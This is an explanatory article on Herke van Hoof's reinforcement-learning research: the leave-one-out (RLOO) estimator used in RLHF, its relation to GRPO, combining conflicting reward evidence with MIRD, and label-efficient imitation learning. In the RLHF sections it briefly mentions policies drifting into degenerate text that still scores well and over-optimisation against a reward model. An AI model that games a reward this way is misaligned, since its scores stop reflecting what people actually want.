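# Herke van Hoof's research on learning from human feedback, guidance and interaction

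## Who van Hoof is and how his work entered RLHF

Herke van Hoof is an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam who works on reinforcement learning (RL), which means training an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in artificial intelligence at the University of Groningen, finished a doctorate at TU Darmstadt under Jan Peters in November 2016, and was a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University in Montreal before moving to Amsterdam. On his University of Amsterdam page, he says he is interested in modular RL, which uses the structure of a problem to share information between tasks and exploit prior knowledge in order to "learn more with less data". Learning from people is one of many topics he has worked on. His University of Amsterdam publication list also includes work on robot hands that detect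 a slipping object, vehicle routing, recommender systems, MRI scanning and the timing of reminders in an exercise app.

One piece of van Hoof's work is now a standard option for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It comes from a 2019 paper on route planning that did not use human feedback.

### What people can tell an agent

An RL agent follows a policy, the rule for choosing its next action in each situation. A reward function scores states or actions, which defines what the agent learns to do. The reward function for a delivery route is easy to write because it is just the negative of the route's length. But nobody can write one for "a helpful answer to this question", so people have to supply the missing information in another form.

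A person can say which of two attempts is better, or rate a single attempt on a scale. Someone who can do the task can demonstrate it. People can also give instructions in words or supply prior knowledge, such as the fact that a mug and a glass both hold drinks. Each form of feedback has drawbacks. A comparison is quick to make but carries at most one bit of information. Ratings are hard to compare because raters use the same scale differently. Demonstrations require a person with the skill, and they take more work if someone must also label what each one shows. Different forms of feedback can also imply different rewards.

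In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) define RLHF broadly as RL that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. They trace many of its techniques to control and robotics, where van Hoof also started. In work on language models, the term usually refers more narrowly to fitting a reward model to human judgements, mostly comparisons, and then training a policy to score well on it.

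Sample efficiency is how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience or data. It differs from human effort, which is the labels, demonstrations, answers or attention that people must supply. A robot that needs a million simulated attempts and one demonstration has poor sample efficiency but requires very little human effort. A method can also improve sample efficiency without changing how much human effort is required.

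### The two stages of RLHF

Developers start from a language model that they have already pretrained on text and fine-tuned on example answers. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the first stage, developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

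Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which raises the probability of the choices people made. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would change nothing.

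In the second stage the language model becomes the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. People take no part in this stage. The score includes a penalty for straying from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The prompt is x, the answer is y, π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without that penalty, the policy can drift into degenerate or repetitive text that scores well, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his RLHF course.

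At first, the second stage usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and a value network, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn from a given point in the text. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on the subject, that the value network is itself a large language model that trains alongside the policy. Van Hoof's contribution concerns the value network.

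### The leave-one-out estimator

PPO's value network is there to reduce noise in training. The simplest way to train a policy, a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, samples an answer y to a prompt x and changes the model's parameters by R · ∇log π(y | x). The gradient gives the direction that makes y more probable, and the reward R scales the step. If all rewards are positive, every sampled answer is made more probable, even the bad ones, and the larger increases for better answers win out only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from R, roughly the reward to expect on this prompt, fixes most of this, because better-than-expected answers then become more probable and worse ones less so. The difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage, and PPO uses its value network to estimate it.

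Van Hoof met the same problem in work on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points. In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) trained a neural network to output tours. Their baseline was the tour the network produces when it always takes its most probable next step, which they found more efficient than a value network. This baseline still requires an extra run of the model for every problem.

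A year later the same three authors found a way to drop the extra run. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, a workshop paper, drew several answers for the same input and let the answers serve as baselines for one another. With k answers and rewards r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

and the update is the average of Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x) over the k answers. Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 4:

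| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 |
| 0 | 2.67 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The first two answers become less probable and the last two more probable. Adding ten to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages, which suits a Bradley-Terry reward model because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

An estimate of the gradient is unbiased if it equals the true gradient on average over many draws. A baseline keeps the estimate unbiased if the term it adds, baseline times ∇log π(yᵢ | x), averages to zero. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇log π(y | x) under the policy is the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero. The baseline here is the mean reward of the other answers, which is independent of yᵢ because the model draws its answers independently.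 The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, which is zero because the average of ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this proof in two lines.

The argument fails if answer i's baseline includes its own reward, because that reward depends on yᵢ. However, this only multiplies the expected gradient by (k − 1)/k, which is three quarters in the example, and doesn't change its direction.

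The method needs no value network because the other answers provide an estimate of the current policy's average reward on this prompt. On a hard prompt, all the rewards are low, and so is the baseline. The drawback is that generating the extra answers takes time.

Kool and colleagues tested the idea on tours of 20 points. They reported that it reached the same performance with fewer routing problems than baselines that used a single sample per problem. The reward was the length of the tour, which a computer measures exactly, so the experiment used no human labels.

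Using the other samples as a baseline was not an entirely new idea. *An online sequence-to-sequence model for noisy speech recognition* (2017) had already used what it called a leave-one-out baseline. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), Kool, van Hoof and Welling credited the idea to VIMCO, a 2016 method by Mnih and Rezende. Their paper focused on a more elaborate estimator that never draws the same answer twice. It beat the plain version on the routing task. But in a test with 10²⁰ possible outputs, where duplicates hardly ever occur, the two estimators had almost the same variance (7.05 against 7.06 on a log scale), and Kool, van Hoof and Welling wrote that the plain one "may be often preferred given its simplicity". Language models also have a vast number of possible answers, and their developers adopted the plain version.

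### From routes to language models

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), most of them at the language-model company Cohere, brought the estimator into RLHF in *Back to Basics*. They called it REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and credited it to the 2019 paper. They argued that RLHF mostly doesn't need PPO's safeguards, which suit agents that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin the policy. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next words, so its updates are much more stable. They found that PPO's main safeguard, which clips large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time, and that switching it off did no harm. Because the reward model scores only finished answers, they also treated the whole answer as a single action, so they didn't need to estimate the value of partial answers.

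They then trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two public datasets of human comparisons, one of summaries and one of dialogues. The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, used in place of a human judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. DPO, in the last row, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
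| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

On summaries, RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10.3 points. Plain REINFORCE, with the average of past rewards as its baseline, beat PPO by 3.1 points, so most of the gain came with the extra answers. The 32-point gap in the last column deserves less weight, because it looks more like the result of a PPO run that went wrong than a fair measure of the algorithm. PPO's answers there averaged about 16 tokens (word pieces), against about 61 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgements against people's or study over-optimisation, where the policy's score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

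RLOO saves memory, computing time and tuning, but it saved no human effort in these experiments, because all the methods used the same human comparisons, about 93,000 pairs for summaries and 112,000 for dialogue. One experiment is relevant to the quality of human evidence. When the researchers added random noise to the reward scores, RLOO's performance fell less than that of RAFT, a method that trains only on the best-ranked of the k answers. However, the noise averaged zero, and RLOO will optimise the wrong thing just as efficiently if a reward model is consistently wrong about what people want.

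RLOO's lower computing needs attracted users, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, which added it to its TRL library in June 2024. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the company's post about the method, reported that RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and trained two to three times as fast. Hugging Face's 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO model won 78.7% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 on the summary task, slightly above the original result. The post also described a problem with low-precision arithmetic, which introduces small rounding errors in each token's probability that RLOO adds up over the whole answer. Hugging Face's implementation kept PPO's clipping, so it often treated the accumulated error as a large policy change and discarded the gradient for 20–40% of each batch, compared with about 3% for PPO.

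### RLOO and GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a better-known related algorithm. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and it spread with the company's R1 model. Lambert calls it "the go-to algorithm for RL on language models". GRPO also samples a group of answers per prompt and uses no value network. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the answer's own, from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

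For rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 4, the group mean is 2, so the differences from the mean are −1, −2, 1 and 2. Multiplying these by 4/3 gives RLOO's advantages. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the general factor, N/(N − 1) for a group of N, and notes that the learning rate can absorb it. GRPO's second step divides the differences by the standard deviation, 1.58, which gives −0.63, −1.26, 0.63 and 1.26. Standardising RLOO's advantages in the same way gives identical values, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves.

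The division is therefore the only real difference between the two advantages, and it changes how much each prompt counts. If four answers are each marked right or wrong and two are right, a right answer has an advantage of 0.67 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO. If only one is right, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO. GRPO thus gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

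Whether that helps is unsettled. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) cites repeated observations that the division stabilises training. But *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models express their uncertainty honestly, reports that dropping the division raised scores by 0.06 on average. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small test on school mathematics, a variant without the division (and without GRPO's adjustment for answer length) reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. This gap is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method.

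The other differences between GRPO and RLOO don't involve how they calculate the advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, although the version of RLOO in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation also clips when it takes several steps on one batch. GRPO usually puts the penalty for moving away from the starting model in a separate term of its objective, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

In 2025 and 2026 GRPO was the usual choice, and RLOO was a common alternative. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises readers to start with GRPO and to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". Researchers still choose RLOO for new work. *NormGym* (2026), which tests how well models handle social norms, trains with RLOO on batches of 64 prompts, with four answers to each. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)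 credits the 2019 paper and applies the RLOO estimator to stored programs instead of newly generated ones. It also tries GRPO's version of the advantage. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) runs both GRPO and RLOO++, a variant that rescales advantages across the whole batch, on mathematics problems.

Much of this recent work involves no human feedback. In *NormGym*, an automatic check provides the reward. The opening example in Hugging Face's documentation trains a small model on mathematics problems, using a program to mark its answers.

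## Learning a reward when human evidence conflicts

Van Hoof has also worked on reward learning, which infers the reward function from human evidence, whereas RLOO improves a policy against a given reward. The evidence can be comparisons, demonstrations or instructions, for example. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) asked what an agent should believe when two pieces of such evidence disagree.

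In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from her words will confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her past choices will be just as confident that she prefers cake. At least one of the programs is misspecified, meaning that it makes a wrong assumption about how human evidence relates to what the person wants. Alice may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in weak moments.

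The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. For each candidate reward, the agent takes the probability that Alice would say what she said and multiplies it by the probability that she would choose what she chose. Here is what happens with some made-up numbers, if the agent starts out with no favourite:

| What Alice really prefers | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Rescaled to sum to 100% |
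| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 58% |

The agent favours pasta, which Alice has neither asked for nor chosen. All three products are tiny, a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, but the rescaling hides how small they are. More realistic models of human bias would help, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can get such a model exactly right. They want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict and to keep a broad spread of possible rewards.

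### Inverse RL and inverse reward design

The paper deals with linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a state's features, such as the number of cakes in the kitchen. The reward is r(s) = θ · f(s), where θ holds the weights and f(s) the features. A policy's feature expectations F are the average totals of each feature over a run, so its expected return is θ · F. Two rewards with quite different weights can lead to the same behaviour and therefore the same feature expectations.

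Inverse RL infers a reward from behaviour by finding weights that would make a set of demonstrations close to optimal. The version in this paper assumes a noisily rational person, who nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest but chooses almost at random between similarly good ones. It returns a reward under which the predicted behaviour has the same feature expectations as the demonstrations.

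Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same kind of reasoning to reward functions that people write by hand. In their example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths and writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive straight through lava when it meets some. Inverse reward design treats the written reward θ̃ only as evidence about the true reward θ*, on the assumption that the designer chose something that worked well in the training environment:

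P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β θ* · F(θ̃))

F(θ̃) is how an agent optimising the written reward behaves in training, and β measures how well the designer writes rewards. There was no lava in training, so a true reward that penalises lava explains the design just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, so a cautious planner steers around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a useful approximation is to let an agent optimise the written reward in the training environment, treat its behaviour as demonstrations, and run inverse RL on them.

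### Four requirements that pull apart

An agent often has to act before it knows exactly what people want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot should earn what reward it can now and ask useful questions. It should also preserve option value, meaning its ability to pursue other goals once it knows more. The paper derives four desiderata for the spread of rewards from this:

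- Coverage: the spread should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other. If errors are rare and affect features independently, the true reward is probably one of these recombinations.
- Trade-offs: it should include all the intermediate exchange rates between features, such as dollars against hours.
- Informativeness: where the two inputs lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the spread should lead to it too.
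- Balance: the behaviours that the two inputs lead to should turn up about equally often.

Informativeness has strong, medium and weak versions. The strong version applies to each feature separately. If both inputs make a robot wash dishes with soap, every reward in the spread must do so too, and the robot never has to ask about soap. The medium version applies only if the inputs lead to the same behaviour on every feature, and the weak version applies only if all the recombinations lead to the same behaviour.

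Strong informativeness conflicts with coverage. Suppose one input gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, and both give pasta 1. Neither input leads the agent to make pasta, so a strongly informative spread rules pasta out. But if both 3s are errors, the true weights are 0 for cake and toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent should make pasta. A spread that covers this case has to keep pasta possible, so it can't also be strongly informative. None of the seven methods in the paper fully meets every requirement.

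### How MIRD works

The paper's main proposal is Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). To draw one reward from the spread, it goes through three steps:

1. Draw a mixing weight b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, each of which follows the first input reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. Run inverse RL on the whole set, as if one person had produced it, and keep the single reward that best explains the mixture.

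Repeating this with new values of b builds up the spread. In the experiments, the distribution for b made lopsided mixtures more likely than even ones.

MIRD therefore mixes behaviour and not weights. Inverse RL matches the feature expectations of the runs, so if a share b of them comes from the first input, the inferred reward leads to

F(θ) = b F₁ + (1 − b) F₂

MIRD has the strong form of informativeness because, if both inputs produce the same amount of some feature, every mixture of them does too. A symmetric distribution for b gives it balance.

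The paper's guarantee also follows from this equation. The true return is linear in the feature expectations, so the true return from following a sampled reward is b times the first input's true return plus (1 − b) times the second's. This weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two returns. If cake-making behaviour is really worth 10 to Alice and toast-making behaviour 4, every reward that MIRD samples leads to behaviour worth between 4 and 10.

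This guarantee is modest, because picking one of the inputs at random has the same worst case. If both inputs are bad, MIRD can be just as bad. The guarantee also assumes that the agent acts with the same noisy rationality as the inverse RL model, and it covers only the environment of the simulated runs.

In the second step, the variant MIRD-IF (for "independent features") simulates runs from all the recombined rewards instead of only the two inputs. This gives it coverage and intermediate trade-offs, but it keeps only the weak form of informativeness. It also loses MIRD's floor, since a recombined reward can lead to behaviour worse than either input's.

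### Choosing a flight

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate trade-offs with an assistant that has to book a flight. Alice has asked for the shortest one, which suggests weights of [−1, −9] on dollars and hours. In the past she has usually bought cheap flights, which suggests [−9, −1]. The scores are:

| Flight | Her request [−1, −9] | Her past choices [−9, −1] | Sum [−10, −10] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
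| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−70** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −100 |

Alice's request leads to the $9 flight and her past choices to the $1 flight. Adding the weights leads to the $2 flight. Although this looks like a sensible compromise, the sum is a single reward with no uncertainty left in it, so the assistant would book without asking her. According to the paper, all four flights should stay possible until the assistant has checked with her.

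MIRD does badly here because the two inputs lead only to the extreme flights, and an even mixture of those averages $5 and 5 hours. The $2 flight also takes 5 hours and costs $3 less. If Alice minds a dollar and an hour equally, both extremes score −10 and the $2 flight scores −7. MIRD's guarantee holds because it scores no worse than −10, but it misses the $2 flight.

The inferred reward has to explain someone who picks the two extreme flights equally often and avoids those in between. A linear reward can do this only with equal weights on dollars and hours. If both weights were negative, the $2 flight would be best, so both must be positive, which implies that Alice likes spending money and spending time on planes. This reward reproduces the mixture among these four flights, but the agent would book a new $20, 20-hour flight if one were offered. MIRD therefore fails the trade-offs requirement,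 as it does whenever the inputs conflict on more than one feature. MIRD-IF also simulates [−1, −1] and [−9, −9], both of which lead to the $2 flight.

### The cooking tests

The experiments took place in a small gridworld kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and then dough into cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

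Q(s, a) − λ · average over sampled rewards of max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Q is the return the agent expects after taking an action. The second term is the option value that the action destroys, compared with doing nothing, and λ sets its weight. The agent can start a plan and stop just before a step that would rule out something Alice might want.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of building the spread, using five random seeds for each. The table shows the conflict between cake and toast described above, where pasta is mildly good, and a case where both inputs favour cake.

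| Method | How it combines the inputs | Inputs conflict | Inputs agree on cake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | Adds the weights | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Puts a bell curve around the average weights | Keeps the flour | Doesn't make cake |
| CC-in | Averages the weights in varying proportions | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| CC-Θ | Averages all the recombined rewards | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
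| Uniform points | Picks a recombined reward at random | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Mixes behaviour from the inputs | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Mixes behaviour from recombined rewards | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

When the inputs conflict, keeping the flour is right if Alice might want pasta, and making dough is right if the inputs correctly rank pasta below cake and toast. The paper scores the same set-up under both assumptions. This confirms that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but it can't show which behaviour is better.

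In the case where the inputs agree, one reward was set by hand and an algorithm inferred the other from a cake already in the kitchen, since somebody had probably wanted it. The Gaussian method failed because its spread is equally wide whether or not the inputs agree. It gave the weight for cake a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent held back.

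A further test measured how well each method balanced two input rewards. One rewarded only toast, with a weight of 1, and the other only cake, with a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The best behaviour was to make dough and stop. The additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF favoured toast least often, because they compare the behaviours the rewards lead to, not the sizes of the weights. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF, whose four recombined rewards include two that favour toast and only one that favours cake.

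In some settings, though, agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF did nothing. If all the simulated runs in a sample make toast, inverse RL can explain them with negative weights on cake and dough, even though zero weights would be enough. Samples like this make dough look harmful, so the agent avoids it. MIRD's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent that follows one sampled reward, and this agent weighs up many.

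This is weak evidence for practical use. The researchers set nearly all the input rewards by hand and had no human participants, so the paper does not measure human effort. Active learning, where the agent picks the questions it expects to learn most from, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), would be the most likely way to reduce this effort, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test it. They also warn that MIRD could need too much computation in realistic environments, since every sample requires its own run of inverse RL. For an agent that only has to preserve option value, they found that the much simpler uniform points method also works well.

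### Combining more kinds of feedback

Most research on combining evidence tries to narrow the range of possible rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved when this should work. Even unlimited data of one type usually leaves several rewards that fit equally well. If each of two sources settles something the other leaves open, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. But the proof assumes that people produce the data exactly as the learning algorithm expects. That assumption is false for Alice, so narrowing the range may rule out the true reward.

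Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far different types of feedback narrow the range of possible rewards. If people make no errors, each judgement that one run is better than another rules out the rewards that would rank them the other way. With five items of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed the range most, because each demonstration counts as better than many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most. Five demonstrations probably take a person more work than five comparisons, so these results don't show which type narrows the range most for the same human effort. The approach also can't account for Alice's conflicting evidence, because "toast is at least as good as cake" and "cake is at least as good as toast" together leave only rewards that are indifferent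 between them.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe three ways to combine feedback types. Developers can start with one type and refine with another, add a supplementary type such as emergency stops, or merge several main types. Merging is closest to MIRD. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on six types of simulated feedback and averaged their outputs. On one simulated running task, the average matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than a typical single type.

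*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together by multiplying their likelihoods, the same rule that fails for Alice. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches training on the true reward, this method scored 100, 100 and 95.3 on three gridworlds, while averaging separate models scored 54.9, 94.1 and 47.3. Adding more types of feedback did not always improve results. On a lunar landing task, all four types together scored 93.5, while demonstrations alone scored 115.7.

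Baur and colleagues also tested misspecification by making one type of feedback less reliable than the model assumed. On two gridworlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38–50% when it was demonstrations. So multiplying likelihoods can still work with a faulty source if enough sound ones outweigh it. This problem is easier than Alice's, because a computer generated all the feedback from one true reward and the model was wrong only about the noise.

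### Pooled judgements in RLHF

RLHF usually trains a single reward model on comparisons from many annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same preferences. Suppose half of them strongly prefer answer A to answer B and the other half strongly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal scores, as it would if every annotator were indifferent. MIRD would keep both possibilities in its distribution over reward functions, but a single score cannot represent both, so the policy gets no signal that it should ask the user.

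Pooling annotators' preferences among more than two answers works like an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, an average of 72.5%, so B gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers A. That may be a reasonable compromise, since 45% of annotators put A last. But if developers first reduce each pair to a majority vote, as many do, this data-cleaning step gives A the highest reward instead.

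Some disagreement comes from unreliable labelling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, when rating how harmful prompts are, annotators who contradict themselves more are also more permissive. Counting only the more consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and counting only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that tend to go in the same direction. A common remedy gives each annotator a reliability parameter, but this treats a person with different values as a noisy judge of the majority's values.

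In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed how much reward can be lost by pooling sources that each depart somewhat from one ideal reward. Let ω be the largest total deviation of any one source's preference probabilities from the ideal over K rounds, with M sources. Their algorithm, which gives comparisons different weights, loses reward on the order of √(K/M) + ω, while simple pooling can lose on the order of ω√K. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and an ω of 50, that is roughly 100 against 5,000, ignoring constants. But if a source is wrong by a fixed amount in every round, as Alice's words or her choices may be, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the loss per round will shrink, however many labels people supply.

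## Learning from demonstrations, instructions and recorded knowledge

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. But people still have to give the demonstrations, and label them if the agent is to follow instructions. Van Hoof and his students have tried to reduce both kinds of work.

### Asking for demonstrations when unsure

A robot that has learned to walk from demonstrations may fall over when one of its joints stiffens. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that detects unfamiliar conditions and requests demonstrations only for those.

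The controller is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value. The program samples several sets of weights, runs the network with each, and uses the average output as the action and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The outputs tend to be similar in conditions that the demonstrations covered and to differ elsewhere. The network's input is a short history of states, actions and rewards, because a change such as a heavier leg can be detected only from how the robot responds to a force.

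The program smooths the uncertainty over the last m steps and stops the robot when the result exceeds c · Ω. Ω is the average uncertainty over the conditions the robot has trained on, and c is a constant that the developers choose. If Ω is 0.2 and c is 1.5, for example, the robot stops when the smoothed uncertainty exceeds 0.3. It then gets demonstrations for the current conditions, retrains on all its data, updates Ω and starts the task again. Ω is zero at first, so the robot always requests demonstrations in the first conditions it meets.

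On a real pendulum robot, with different weights attached to the pole, higher uncertainty went with lower reward, so uncertainty was a useful warning of failure. Thakur and colleagues tested the requests for demonstrations in simulation, comparing the selective controller with a baseline that made a request in every new set of conditions. In one test, the first two sets were similar and the third was different. After two requests each, the selective controller had earned more reward, because the baseline had used its second request on conditions it could nearly handle already. The researchers had chosen this order to check that the method worked. When they randomised the order, the selective controller came close to the baseline's reward with fewer requests. They plotted the reduction in requests for several settings but gave no overall percentage. Lowering c or smoothing less led to more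 requests with little gain in reward.

The demonstrators were controllers that the researchers had trained in advance, not people, so the study counts requests and doesn't measure anyone's time. A human demonstrator would have to be available whenever the robot stopped, which could be a larger burden than giving the demonstrations.

### Cutting and labelling long recordings

Niklas Höpner (Hoepner in some of his papers), a doctoral student of van Hoof's, worked on reducing the number of labels needed to train instruction-following policies. Roboticists can collect long recordings by asking people to steer a robot arm remotely and play with objects. These recordings contain useful behaviour, such as opening a drawer or moving a block, but nothing marks where one action ends and the next begins. An instruction-following policy needs short segments, each labelled with the instruction it carries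 out.

In *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025) used a small set of labelled segments to cut and label the remaining recordings. Their method, Play Segmentation, trains a network to predict whether a stretch of recording contains exactly one completed instruction, and which one.

For the first prediction, the network needs examples of bad cuts as well as good ones, but people have labelled only good ones. The researchers make bad cuts by shifting, shortening and lengthening the labelled segments. If "open the drawer" runs from step 100 to step 150, steps 110–160, 100–130 and 90–150 can all be used as bad cuts.

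To divide a new recording, the program looks for the most probable set of cuts:

P(cuts | recording) = ∏ₜ P(cut or no cut at step t | observations since the previous cut)

Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that an instruction ends at step 25 of a 60-step recording. If the program cuts there, the probability that the next instruction ends at step 60 is 80%. If it doesn't, the probability that one long instruction ends at step 60 is 10%. Ignoring the other steps, cutting at step 25 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and not cutting scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

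A long recording can be cut in too many ways to try them all. The program therefore uses dynamic programming, which finds the best way to cut the recording up to each step and reuses those results for later steps. The computation still grows with the cube of the recording's length, so the program processes long recordings in windows. If a window ends in the middle of an instruction, the next window begins where that instruction started.

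The program then labels the segments and adds them to the original set, and an imitation learning algorithm trains a policy on the combined set.

### How many labels this saves

Hoepner and colleagues used two simulated environments. In BabyAI, an agent in a gridworld has to go to a named object, such as a red key, among seven distractors. A bot supplied all the demonstrations, including long recordings in which it completed ten tasks in a row. CALVIN is a dataset from a simulated robot arm at a table, with 34 types of task. People steered the arm for about 24 hours, and human annotators labelled some segments.

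The researchers kept 10% of the labels in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN, then added automatically labelled segments until the dataset was as large as the original. They compared Play Segmentation with randomly chosen segments and with UnLoc and TriDet, two video segmentation methods that they adapted to crop a single action out of a longer window. They also tested segments with correct boundaries and automatic labels, to show how much of any drop in performance came from wrong boundaries. The BabyAI score is the share of tasks the policy solved. The CALVIN score is the average number of instructions, in a sequence of five, that the policy completed before its first failure.

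| Training data | BabyAI | CALVIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the human or bot labels | 90.7% | 1.70 |
| 50% of the labels | 80.5% | 1.41 |
| 25% of the labels | 64.5% | 1.23 |
| 10% of the labels | 54.4% | 0.87 |
| Starting labels + correctly cut segments | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| Starting labels + Play Segmentation | 70.2% | 1.48 |
| Starting labels + UnLoc | 58.3% | 1.32 |
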